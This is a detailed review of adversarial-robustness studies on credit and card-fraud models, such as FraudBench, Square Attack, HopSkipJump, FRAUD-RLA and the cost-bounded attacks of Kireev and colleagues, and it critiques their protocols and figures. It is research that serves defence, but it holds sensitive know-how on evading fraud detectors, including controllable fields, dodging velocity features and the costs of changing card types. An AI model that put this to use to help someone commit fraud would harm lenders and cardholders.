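Some attacks, like CAPGD, repair each altered record so that it satisfies the lender's rules, while others don't enforce the rules. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much this choice affects robustness test results. They hold the data, model, budget and random seed fixed and vary only how the test handles the rules and the fields an attacker can't change. On Lending Club loans, the number of valid successful attacks ranges from about 4 to more than 2,800.

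### Data, models and budget

FraudBench covers Lending Club, IEEE-CIS, the European card data and Sparkov. To save computing time, Zeng and colleagues drew 10% of each dataset and used 60% of that sample for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. By these proportions, the Lending Club test set has about 26,800 loans, about 5,360 of which defaulted. The fraud test sets have about 410 frauds for IEEE-CIS, 150 for Sparkov and only 10 for the European data.

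The three models are XGBoost, a neural network with two hidden layers, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. Zeng and colleagues ran each main experiment with three random seeds.

The main attack is CAPGD with ten steps and an L-infinity budget of ε = 0.1 on the processed data. Numerical fields are standardised, so the attack can change each by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Using the standard deviations Niewzwaag and colleagues report for their smaller Lending Club file, that is $6,164 of annual income or $836 of loan amount, and an applicant could believably misstate either by that much. The attack can also move every category column by 0.1, a change no applicant could make.

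### Filtering, repairing and masking

Under the unrestricted protocol, the attack may change any column and nobody checks the altered records. The filtered protocol runs the same attack, then discards every altered record that breaks a rule. For Lending Club, the rules include the instalment formula, a valid loan term and inequalities such as open accounts not exceeding total accounts.

The third protocol enforces rules during the attack. On Lending Club, it recalculates the instalment from the current amount, rate and term after each step. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it repairs categories by setting the column with the largest value in each group to 1 and the others to 0, so that a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Zeng and colleagues run this protocol with and without a mask that locks the fields the attacker can't control.

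The mask is necessary because a valid record may still be one the attacker could never produce. A loan file with a slightly better credit-bureau history breaks no rule, but the applicant can't edit that history. Repair ensures validity, and the mask limits the attack to changes the applicant or fraudster could make.

Zeng and colleagues' main measure is the number of feasible-flipped records, where the attack changes the model's decision and the altered record obeys every rule. These are the averages for the undefended neural network.

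| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules enforced in the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Rules enforced, with mask | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

The European card data serve as a control. Their fields are anonymized combinations of the original variables, so there are no rules to enforce and, as expected, filtering changes nothing.

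### Why the Lending Club count jumps

The filtered count makes the model look nearly immune, the same false reassurance that Simonetto and colleagues had found in their own benchmark.

But the size of the jump depends on an unusual baseline. Zeng and colleagues describe the unrestricted attack as unmodified CAPGD, but Simonetto and colleagues' published version already recalculates formula-determined fields after every step. The increase from 3.7 to 2,071 therefore mostly measures the effect of restoring that recalculation. When Simonetto and colleagues left out the recalculation after each step, the RLN network still caught only 5.3% of Lending Club defaulters, compared with 0.2% under the full attack. A count as low as 3.7 probably requires an attack with no information about the rules.

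FraudBench also omits an obvious intermediate test, running the unrestricted attack and repairing the record once at the end. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach in AURORA, a general tool for testing tabular models. After an attack perturbs a record, AURORA rounds whole-number fields and, for each categorical field, keeps only the column with the largest value. For loans, a final repair would do what the lender's own software does.

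Locking fields raised the Lending Club count from 2,071 to 2,832 by making all the altered records valid. The attack changed almost as many decisions without the mask, about 2,829, but only 73.2% of them involved valid records. The mask probably prevents more invalid records than the repair because the repair covers only the instalment, while the mask locks fields involved in the other rules, including the numbers of open and total accounts.

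### Where the predictive fields are

On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect, reducing the number of decisions the attack changed with valid records from 93.7 to 4.3. Every altered record was valid with the mask, whereas the unmasked attack changed about 198 decisions in total, including those with invalid records.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the fields an attacker controls overlap with the fields that predict the outcome. A borrower supplies the loan amount, income, purpose and term, and the Lending Club network relies on such fields enough that the masked attack changes as many decisions as the unmasked one. A card customer chooses the amount, the product and an email address, but the IEEE-CIS network apparently relies more on information that the payment processor calculates. According to Aitken's *Py: Clustering Credit Card Fraud*, the processor, Vesta,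 engineered 339 of the transaction fields, including rankings and counts.

The explanation fits the numbers, but the count of 4.3 could make card fraud look harder than it is. Aitken suggests that one engineered field might record how often a card appeared with a given internet address and email in 24 hours. A thief can't edit that number directly, but can lower it by spreading purchases over several days or using a new email address. The mask locks the field, so it rules out these indirect changes too. A more realistic attack would change the purchases and then recalculate the features.

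### Categories that cannot change, and some that can change too freely

At this budget, enforcing the rules stops the attack from changing any category on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, although Zeng and colleagues present enforcement as a way to keep categorical changes valid. Before the repair step, the attack can lower the true category's column from 1 to no less than 0.9 and raise the others from 0 to no more than 0.1. The true category's column is therefore still the largest, so the repair always restores that category.

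The consequences are greatest on Sparkov. Its 11 fields become 75 columns, about 67 of which represent the state, merchant category and gender. The network's PR-AUC falls from 0.626 to 0.005 under the unrestricted attack but only to 0.440 when the attack repairs categories. Most of the damage thus came from purchases that were partly in one category and partly in others. A real thief can buy from a different kind of shop, but ε = 0.1 forbids this, so the count of 17 valid successes leaves out an obvious tactic.

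On Lending Club, the checker may instead accept impossible loans. In Zeng and colleagues' description, the rules require a valid category only for the loan term, and the repair corrects only the instalment. If the checker doesn't test the other categorical fields, a loan with a fractional mix of purposes would still count as valid. The mask doesn't prevent this, since purpose is among the fields a borrower can change. At least two-thirds of the 188 processed columns represent categories, so such mixes could account for many of the 2,832 successes. Applying the category repair to every categorical field would show how many successes remain.

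### PR-AUC against chance

The table compares the neural network's PR-AUC with the chance level and with the lowest possible score. That minimum is above zero, because even the worst ranking has some precision once it reaches the positives. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that for a share of positives π the minimum is

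PR-AUC_min = 1 + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π) / π.

| | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov | European cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.107 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Chance | 0.200 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Clean | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 | 0.683 |
| Unrestricted | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.598 |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 0.433 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| Rules enforced | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.440 | – |
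| Rules enforced, with mask | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 | – |

Relative to random ranking, the unrestricted attack does more damage on Lending Club than on IEEE-CIS, although Zeng and colleagues report a larger percentage drop in score on IEEE-CIS (82.6%, compared with 65.9% on Lending Club). After the attack, the IEEE-CIS network still does about twice as well as random ranking. On Lending Club the score falls to its minimum, which means that the network now ranks nearly every borrower who repaid as riskier than nearly every defaulter.

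The Lending Club score is slightly below 0.107, the minimum possible for data with 20% defaults, so the attacked loans must have included a smaller share of defaulters. A share of 19.6% would lower the minimum to 0.105. Zeng and colleagues' sampling method preserves the share of defaults, so they probably attacked only part of the test set, but they don't say how many loans. The 2,832 changed decisions would be 11% of the total if they attacked all 26,800 loans, but 57% if they attacked 5,000.

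The count of 2,832 includes both defaulters whom the model approves after the attack and good borrowers whom it refuses. The paper doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell from this count how many bad loans a lender would have made.

For the European cards, the drop from 0.683 to 0.598 is much smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which is 0.189 even without an attack. The test set has about ten frauds, so the rank of a single fraud can change the score a lot. CAPGD changed no decisions on these data under any seed.

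### Filtering and the ranking of models

Zeng and colleagues compared the neural network with XGBoost and the ensemble using Square Attack, a black-box method that needs the model's outputs but not its gradients. They ran it only under the unrestricted and filtered protocols. Each cell gives PR-AUC without filtering, then with it.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
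| Lending Club | 0.121 → 0.305 | 0.179 → 0.360 | 0.139 → 0.367 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 → 0.432 | 0.037 → 0.548 | 0.063 → 0.516 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 → 0.625 | 0.109 → 0.678 | 0.074 → 0.507 |
| European cards | 0.651 → 0.651 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.728 → 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering moves the neural network from first place to last and XGBoost from last to first. On Lending Club, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost with filtering and leads by 0.007. XGBoost leads on Sparkov with or without filtering, but the other two models swap places. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the protocol can determine which model a lender would choose.

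The reversals are real, but the filtered scores don't measure robustness. According to the paper, these scores are calculated on the altered records that passed the check. Yet CAPGD left virtually no valid records on IEEE-CIS, and the filtered score there is 0.433 with a standard deviation of 0.033, exactly as on clean data. A score calculated on an empty or nearly empty set could not match so closely, so the software almost certainly restored the original record whenever the altered one failed the check.

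Under Square Attack too, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its clean scores on Lending Club, IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. If XGBoost and the ensemble behave the same way, the filtered ranking is close to a ranking of the models on clean data. Unsurprisingly, the best model on clean data isn't always the best under an unrestricted attack. Zeng and colleagues warn against reading the filtered PR-AUC as intrinsic robustness, and the same warning applies to rankings based on it. A lender choosing between these models would need their scores under an attack that enforces the rules and locks the right fields. FraudBench provides those scores for the neural network but not for XGBoost.

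### Defences

The defence comparison uses the masked protocol for Lending Club, IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, and the unrestricted attack for the European cards. The first three columns are PR-AUC scores for the neural network.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping outliers | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
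| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European cards | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training moves the Lending Club ranking from inverted to well above chance, and the gain of 0.211 is far larger than the variation between seeds. The gains on IEEE-CIS (0.041) and Sparkov (0.076) are less certain, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05 over three seeds.

But the trained network's 0.316 under attack is also higher than the undefended network's 0.308 on clean data, and the same is true on IEEE-CIS. Adversarial training may have made the network a better credit model in general, since the original scored below XGBoost's near-clean 0.360 and had room to improve. Or the network may have learned to recognise altered files, as the Twente networks did. The paper doesn't give the trained network's clean score, which would help to distinguish these explanations. A clean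 score below 0.316 would mean that the attack had made the files easier for the network to classify.

Zeng and colleagues also trained the network on CAPGD examples at the same budget as the test. Djilani and colleagues found that, for models that learn from examples in the prompt, protection against CAPGD largely disappeared once the attacker added an evolutionary search. FraudBench doesn't test its defended networks against such a search, so 0.316 may be too optimistic.

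Clipping limits each numerical value to within three standard deviations of its mean in the training data. An attack that moves a value by 0.1 standard deviations rarely pushes it past that limit, so clipping has no effect on most altered records. It can still do harm by removing information from genuine extreme values. An unusually large payment is often a sign of fraud, and clipping hides how large it is, which may be why the Sparkov score fell from 0.501 to 0.326. Zeng and colleagues don't report how clipping affects clean data, so some of that fall may be unrelated to the attack.

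On IEEE-CIS, the ensemble scores 0.030, just below chance, while the neural network inside it scores 0.412 alone. The masked protocol uses CAPGD, which needs gradients, but one of the ensemble's three members is an XGBoost model, which has none. The paper doesn't explain how the attack handled that member, so the ensemble's low scores are weak evidence that combining models makes them more vulnerable.

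### Small samples, missing costs and untested trees

Three seeds and a 10% sample are enough to establish the large effects on Lending Club, but not the small ones on rare frauds. The masked attack changed an average of 4.3 decisions on IEEE-CIS and 13 on Sparkov, so a few transactions could change those results considerably. The full datasets would give ten times as many frauds, including about 100 in the European test set.

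Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 0.1 is a standard stress test, not a model of an attacker's costs. Every field can change by up to the same number of standard deviations, whether changing it costs nothing or requires a forged payslip. The number of successful attacks also doesn't measure how much money an issuer would lose.

The lack of a rule-enforcing attack on XGBoost matters more for lenders because the model is common in production, which is why Zeng and colleagues included it. FraudBench could add such an attack without changing its models, since suitable methods already exist. Djilani and colleagues had already used one, MOEVA, against XGBoost on Lending Club loans. Silva and colleagues offer rule-enforcing versions of four black-box attacks and demonstrated their tool on CatBoost, another gradient-boosted tree program, though for detecting network intrusions.

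HopSkipJump, another black-box method, gives further reason for caution about the tree results. It is slow, so Zeng and colleagues ran it only in part. On the European cards, it reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.002, which is chance level, whereas Square Attack left it at 0.774. Either Square Attack missed most of the weaknesses, or HopSkipJump made larger changes. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether HopSkipJump had to stay within ε = 0.1, so the two attacks may have had different budgets.

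## Card-fraud and credit models attacked without access to their gradients

An outsider who can't calculate a model's gradients can develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one, or query the real model and use its outputs to guide the attack. The first method requires data similar to the lender's or card issuer's, and the second requires many queries. Both work on tree models, where gradient attacks don't work directly.

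### Searching with the model's answers

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the main black-box method in FraudBench, is based on random search and needs the model's probabilities. It changes a random group of inputs, queries the model again, and keeps the change if the probability of the right answer has fallen. Nearly every input stays at the edge of the budget, ε above or below its original value. The method was built for images and uses up to 10,000 queries per image. Its groups are square patches of neighbouring pixels, because image networks react strongly to such patches. The columns of a loan file have no natural neighbours, so the attack loses that advantage on financial data.

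*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs only the model's final decision. The attack starts from an input that already gets the desired answer and moves it towards the original, stopping just before the answer changes back. It then tests small random changes around that point and uses the resulting decisions to estimate which way the decision boundary faces. It steps in that direction and moves towards the original again, which produces a closer adversarial example, then repeats the cycle. On small colour photographs, the attack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image to match established white-box attacks.

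Square Attack searches for the most damaging change within a fixed ε, while HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, with no limit on its size. This may explain why HopSkipJump did so much more harm to XGBoost on the European card data in FraudBench. On Lending Club, Zeng and colleagues found that the two attacks had almost the same effect, with a PR-AUC of 0.179 under Square Attack and 0.185 under HopSkipJump.

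### Small changes that fool tree ensembles

The applicant from the first worked example has an income of $43,384 and a debt ratio of 35.39. In an invented ensemble of two small trees, the first tree adds 0.3 to the risk score if income is below $45,000, and the second adds 0.2 if the debt ratio is above 35. The lender refuses anyone who scores 0.4 or more, so it refuses this applicant, who scores 0.5.

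Raising the applicant's income by $100 crosses no threshold, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Raising it by $1,616 lowers the score to 0.2, and the loan is approved. Lowering the debt ratio by 0.39 points also gets the loan approved, and is the smaller change in standardised units (0.022 against 0.026). Both changes are well within ε = 0.05, so the model is still vulnerable, although the zero gradient makes the weakness harder to find.

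Kantchelian and colleagues found the smallest such change exactly. They represented every threshold in the ensemble as a yes-or-no variable and required the answers to be consistent, since an income below $44,000 is also below $45,000. The record must reach exactly one leaf in each tree, and the leaf values must add up to the opposite decision. A solver then searches for the record closest to the original that meets these constraints. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble, but the solver worked on the ordinary models they tested. The formulation can also include simple domain constraints, such as allowing only one category per field. The instalment formula would not fit directly because it is non-linear.

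On 100 images of handwritten digits, boosted trees and a random forest were the easiest of the seven models to fool under all four distance measures. They were also among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, while two linear models with error rates of 1.5% took larger changes to fool. High accuracy on ordinary data therefore did not indicate robustness. It is uncertain how far this applies to lending, because an attacker can change any pixel independently, which may not be true of the fields in a loan application.

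### Training trees for the worst case

Ordinary decision trees are split at the threshold that best separates good and bad cases in the training data. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) choose the threshold that separates them best after an attacker has moved every record as harmfully as ε allows. Only records within ε of the threshold can be moved across it. With an income threshold of $45,000 and an ε of $3,082, applicants with incomes between $41,918 and $48,082 could land on either side. The robust method would favor a threshold with fewer applicants near it, or a split on a different field.

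In their ten-point example, the best ordinary split classifies eight points correctly, but an attacker can move all ten across it, reducing accuracy to zero. A split on the other field makes one more error on unaltered data, but still classifies seven points correctly under any allowed attack.

Some methods for training robust decision trees approximate the worst case for each possible split, because finding it exactly would take exponential time if done naively. These approximations also work in XGBoost. GROOT, the algorithm in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), fits trees about a hundred times faster than the best earlier method. It has a setting that trades accuracy for ordinary users against robustness to attackers.

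*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several of these methods on six datasets, including German credit records and the IEEE-CIS card payments. Random forests built with GROOT or the 2019 method gave the best accuracy for their training time, both with and without attack. But methods that trained efficiently tended to produce models whose robustness took a long time to verify with Kantchelian and colleagues' solver. Verification time also grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. A lender that wants proof of robustness may therefore spend longer on verification than on training.

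Gerlach and colleagues set the budget by looking for the ε at which an exact attack overturns about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. On the credit and fraud data, that ε generally shrank as trees got deeper, so deeper forests were easier to fool. This way of setting the budget has the same weakness as the Twente group's choice of 0.1. Gerlach and colleagues also limited the larger datasets to 10,000 records and sampled them to make the classes more equal, so the fraud results come from data with much less class imbalance than real fraud data.

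As in the Twente study, protection against one kind of attack can fail against another. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on more than 11 million altered images of digits, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The hardened model was slightly more accurate than the original, and fooling it required changing many more pixels. But the hardened model was easier to fool than the original when the attacker could spread small changes over the whole image.

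### A substitute trained on the target's own data

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested a transfer attack on the European card data. They used a logistic regression as the substitute. It caught 92% of frauds, but only 17% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. When they applied FGSM with ε = 2.2 to the frauds it had caught, its recall fell to 56%. They then tested a random forest on 36 altered frauds that had fooled the substitute, and it misclassified 34 of them, which gives the paper's 94% transfer rate.

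The rate excludes every altered fraud that failed against the substitute. The test set held about 100 frauds, so the 34 successes are about a third of them. Some of the excluded records might also have evaded the forest, but Fok and colleagues didn't test them. They also don't report how many of the 36 frauds the forest detected before the alteration. The forest was the only target, so the result can't show whether the records would evade boosted trees or neural networks.

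Fok and colleagues used a very large budget. They left the data unscaled, so FGSM moved every field by 2.2 of its own units. In one example, a payment of 19.73 becomes 17.53 and occurs 2.2 seconds later, while all 28 anonymous components move by 2.2. The first component has a standard deviation of about 2 and the last about 0.33, so the step is roughly one standard deviation for the first and nearly seven for the last. FraudBench's gradient attack, limited to a tenth of a standard deviation, changed no decisions on this dataset. Because every field moved by the same number and only the units differ, the small changes in time and amount don't support Fok and colleagues' interpretation that the attack targets abstract features.

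Recall also stopped falling once ε passed 2.2, which shouldn't happen with a logistic regression. Each increase in ε lowers every fraud's score by a fixed amount, so a large enough budget would hide them all. Fok and colleagues suggest that large changes push frauds too far from the original data, but a linear model has no such limit. Rounding is a more likely cause. If the software stores a probability extremely close to 1 as exactly 1, the calculated gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the record. In that case the attack never changed the frauds with the highest scores, and the 36 passed on to the forest were the easier ones.

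A simple control would add or subtract 2.2 at random in every field and measure how often the forest fails. Without it, we can't tell how much of the transfer comes from the substitute's gradient rather than the size of the change.

The two models also learned from the same dataset, but a thief is unlikely to have the issuer's labelled payments. Djilani and colleagues' transferred attacks on TabPFNv2 were much weaker when the substitute model learned from a different sample of loans.

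### Near-total success without a stated limit

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, report much higher success rates with a query attack. On credit-card approval data, it succeeded between 95.7% and 97.6% of the time against seven trained models, including XGBoost, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression. It also succeeded 100% of the time against RoBERTa, a language model, before any training on the task, but RoBERTa was only 53% accurate at that point, so it had little accuracy to lose.

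The method ranks the fields by SHAP value and changes the most influential ones until the decision flips. It then searches between the last record that did not flip the decision and the first that did. Finally, it moves fields back towards their original values as far as possible without losing the new decision.

The paper gives no numerical limit on the total change and doesn't report how much the records changed. Its formulas include an ε, but the experiments specify only a step size of 0.1 and at most ten iterations. The step size doesn't establish a limit, because the paper uses it in one part as a distance added to a field and in another as a fraction of the way back to the original. The attack on the random forest reached 100% success with a step of 0.3, so larger changes evidently make the attack more successful. Without a limit, success is trivial, because a refused applicant can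 submit the file of someone the model approves.

Kazoom and colleagues also don't report the number of queries, only iterations, and one iteration can involve several queries. By their formula, the final stage alone can take as many queries as the number of fields times the number of updates allowed per field, or 150 for 15 fields and 10 updates. Attacks on seven of the eight credit models averaged exactly ten iterations, the maximum. Every attack on those models therefore apparently ran to the limit, even though the algorithm is supposed to stop as soon as it succeeds.

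Using SHAP values conflicts with the claim that the attacker sees only decisions. Calculating them requires either the model's internals or its outputs on many altered records. The paper doesn't count these additional queries or explain how an outsider would obtain the values.

The update rule is also flawed, because the sign of a field's SHAP value doesn't show which direction of change would reduce the risk. In an appendix, Kazoom and colleagues argue that the attacker should move the most influential field in the direction of that sign. In the logistic example, low income and high debt both add to the applicant's risk, so both signs are positive. The rule would raise income, which reduces the risk, but it would also raise the debt ratio, which increases it. Reversing the sign would lower the debt ratio but also lower income.

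The paper says that every edit obeys the permitted ranges, number types and business rules, but it doesn't list the rules for credit approval, name any fields the attack can't change or report a check of the altered records. Despite its high success rates, the study therefore offers little evidence about what a real applicant could do.

### A thief who does not know the card's history

A fraud detector computes many of its features from past payments with the same card or at the same terminal. Earlier attacks on a banking fraud detector assumed that the thief could read that history through malware planted on the customer's device. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption.

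One attack on card-fraud detectors divides a payment's features into those the thief controls, those the thief knows but can't change, and those the thief can't see. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to earn more reward. The program chooses the controllable values, submits the payment and earns a reward if the detector accepts it, so every query is also a real fraud attempt. There is no perturbation budget, since the thief has no original record to stay close to and people inspect only the few payments the system flags. A separate rule rejects values among the most extreme 10% in the training data.

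The table shows the average share of frauds accepted up to each point. The "mimicry" column gives the best result from copying the statistics of genuine payments, and the last column gives the share of frauds the model misses without any attack.

| Data and model | Outside the thief's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Mimicry | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest | Nothing | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% | 18% |
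| Simulated, forest | Card and terminal histories, both unseen | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% | 18% |
| Simulated, neural network | Nothing | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% | 19% |
| Simulated, neural network | Card and terminal histories, both unseen | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% | 19% |
| European cards, forest | 25% of features known, 50% unseen | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% | 9% |
| European cards, neural network | 25% of features known, 50% unseen | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% | 10% |

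The simulated data give the clearest evidence because their features have known meanings. A thief who can neither see nor change the card's history succeeds almost every time against the neural network, but 4,000 attempts against the forest achieve little more than ordinary fraud does. Apparently, the few values the thief controls can outweigh the card's history in the network but not in the forest. For the European data, Lunghi and colleagues chose the controllable features at random from the anonymous components, which no thief could set directly.

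The forest's good results are consistent with the digit experiments. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver uses every threshold in the ensemble, while this attacker sees only whether a payment went through. A forest can have many weak points that are hard to find by trial and error. Djilani and colleagues' direct search also missed many changes that caused their random forest to misclassify.

Lunghi and colleagues balanced the classes, so half the payments were fraudulent. With the precision and recall reported on the simulated data, the forest would wrongly block about 4% of honest payments. An issuer would probably tolerate far fewer false alarms and so miss more frauds, making the thief's task easier than in the experiment.

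### What each attacker is given

The attacks differ so much in the information they use that their success rates aren't comparable.

| Attack | Data | Answers from the target | Other knowledge | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | Probabilities, up to 10,000 queries | None | Fixed ε |
| HopSkipJump | None | Decisions, up to 25,000 queries in its tests | None | None fixed, but seeks the smallest |
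| Fok and colleagues | The target's own dataset | None | None | 2.2 units per field |
| Kazoom and colleagues | Examples of the desired class, for targeted attacks | Decisions, number not reported | SHAP values | No number given |
| Lunghi and colleagues | None | Acceptance or refusal of up to 4,000 payments | How the features are built, some card details | No extreme values |

Fok and colleagues' attacker has the most useful data but learns nothing from the target model. Kazoom and colleagues' attacker supposedly sees only the target's decisions, but it also receives a ranking of the fields that most affect them. Of the three financial studies, only FRAUD-RLA makes the attacker learn from failed attempts that could have negative consequences.

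### Query limits, delayed answers and blocked cards

Query limits hinder these attacks much more on some systems than on others. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, so HopSkipJump could make 25,000 queries there in about 14 minutes. A loan applicant who gets one decision per application, without a probability, couldn't use Square Attack and would make almost no progress with HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump also sends many similar records in a short time, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that a system could treat this as a sign of fraud.

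In FRAUD-RLA's formal model, a refusal may block the card as well as the payment, but the experiments continue with the next transaction. When the thief controls every feature, about 255 of the first 300 attempts against the random forest fail. When the card and terminal histories are hidden, about 2,880 of 4,000 fail. If each refusal blocked one card, the thief would need thousands of stolen cards to complete the second experiment. The neural network is much easier to attack, with only about 120 failures in 4,000 attempts under the same conditions.

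An attacker learns more slowly and less reliably when the detector's decisions are delayed. In the experiments, the attacker gets the detector's decision immediately after each payment, and Lunghi and colleagues leave delays from human review to future work. They also note that issuers update their models as fraud changes, so a pattern that took thousands of attempts to find may stop working. Their experiments keep the detector fixed and allow up to 4,000 attempts, with no limit on how frequently the attacker can make them.

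Some defences try to increase the number of queries an attacker needs. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) does this by combining feature selection, extra training data and several models. Such a defence is more valuable if the issuer also blocks cards after refusals. Neither measure would slow an attacker who prepares the records on a substitute model and submits each one once. That attacker's main obstacle is getting suitable data, and Lunghi and colleagues consider labelled fraud records hard for a thief to obtain.

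## Budgets counted in money and profit instead of distance

An attacker spends money on stolen cards, forged documents and failed attempts, but a limit on distance doesn't measure these costs. An L-infinity budget limits only the largest change to any one field, so an attacker can change fifty fields as freely as one. Zeng and colleagues suggest replacing or supplementing FraudBench's ε with limits based on money, profit and the attacker's costs. Researchers had already tried such limits on card payments, loan applications and company accounts.

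The problem with distance is clearest with categorical features. Changing the device from Android to iPhone covers the same distance as changing the card from Visa to Mastercard. Kireev and colleagues price the device change at $0.10, because software can disguise a device, and the card change at $20, because the thief has to buy another stolen card.

### A spending limit and a profit margin

In the paper they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, Kireev and colleagues give every change a price and add up the prices:

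c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + … + c_d(x_d, x′_d)

A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed sum B to spend and looks for a valid record that reverses the model's decision, subject to

c(x, x′) ≤ B.

A utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g(x), which is the money that a successful attack brings in. This attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches a margin τ:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ, which is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

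The spending limit for each record therefore rises with the amount at stake. With τ = 0, the attacker gives up once the cost exceeds the gain.

Suppose a detector blocks purchases that score above 0.5 and gives a thief's purchase a score of 0.70. The prices below come from the paper, but the effects on the score are invented.

| Change | Price | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.06 |
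| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.09 |
| Card type | $20.00 | 0.16 |

Changing the device and the email together lowers the score only to 0.55. The cheapest successful attack changes the card and the device, which costs $20.10 and lowers the score to 0.48. A cost-bounded thief with $10 can't afford this attack, but one with $30 can carry it out even on a $15 purchase, at a loss of $5.10. A utility-bounded thief with τ = 0 skips the $15 purchase but carries out a $150 one for a profit of $129.90. A thief who required a profit of at least $130 would skip both purchases.

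Kireev and colleagues search for such attacks one change at a time, always choosing the change that lowers the score most per dollar. In the example, this search changes the device, then the email, then the card, and spends $20.30, which is 20 cents more than necessary. In their experiments, the median attack cost the minimum, but a few attacks that cost far more raised the average to 1.8 times the minimum.

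The search uses the model to score thousands of altered records, and the prices leave out any cards a thief would lose in such testing. Kireev and colleagues note that an attacker could deduct the expected cost of detection from the gain, but their experiments on card payments use just the purchase amount as the gain.

### Profits from undefended models

On the IEEE-CIS card payments, the attacker could change only the three fields in the table. Averaged over a logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a $10 budget and 57% with $30. The paper also reports 68% with unlimited spending, which is hard to explain because all three changes together cost $20.30, so $30 already covers them. TabNet was the easiest target, and the attack could fool it with nearly every record, for an average profit of about $125. The logistic regression was much harder to fool,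 but it was only 62% accurate on data where guessing gives 50%.

The second financial dataset holds about 300,000 applications to the lender Home Credit, and the attacker could change 28 of 33 fields. Average profits ranged from $400,000 to $600,000 per successful application. They are this large mostly because gain is defined as the whole loan, as if the borrower never repaid any of it. An applicant who exaggerates but intends to repay gains much less.

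### Matching the defence to the attacker

Kireev and colleagues then trained TabNet against each kind of attacker. They compared the results with a model that simply ignores every field the attacker can change and is therefore immune to these attacks. The table shows accuracy on unaltered records.

| Defence | IEEE-CIS | Home Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Against a small spending limit | 0.73 ($1) | 0.68 ($10) |
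| Against a large spending limit | 0.66 ($30) | 0.63 ($4,000) |
| Against a wide profit margin | 0.75 ($500) | 0.68 ($1 million) |
| Against a narrow profit margin | 0.68 ($0) | 0.57 ($300,000) |
| Mutable fields ignored | 0.685 | 0.556 |

The defence worked when it matched the attacker, and cost-bounded attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more than the defender had assumed. But on IEEE-CIS the strictest defences are less accurate than the model that ignores the three fields, so an issuer worried about a $30 attacker would do better to delete those fields. On Home Credit, deleting 28 fields leaves a model barely better than guessing, so adversarial training is much more useful there.

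On Home Credit, training against attackers with a fixed spending limit gave little protection from profit-seeking ones, who sometimes earned more against the model trained with a $4,000 limit than against the undefended model. A single limit doesn't fit every loan, because nobody would spend $4,000 to obtain a small loan, while an attacker would spend far more to obtain a large one. Training against profit-seekers helped against both kinds of attacker, and with a margin of $1 million it cut the success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend training against profit-seekers when defenders don't know what the attacker wants.

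That recommendation assumes that the attacker can't change the gain. In an extended version of the paper, Kireev and colleagues also let the thief change the purchase amount. Every defended model still did better than the undefended one, but some models trained against a wide margin now held up better than models with stricter training. The test counts each $1 added to the purchase as a $1 cost to the thief, which is strange because the money belongs to the cardholder.

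### The price of a lie about income

Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands cheap attacks also withstands the same attacks at a higher price. An overestimate is dangerous, and the Home Credit prices probably include one. The applicant's cost is set at $1 for each extra $1 of stated income, which might be right for someone who has to borrow or earn the money, but not for someone who lies.

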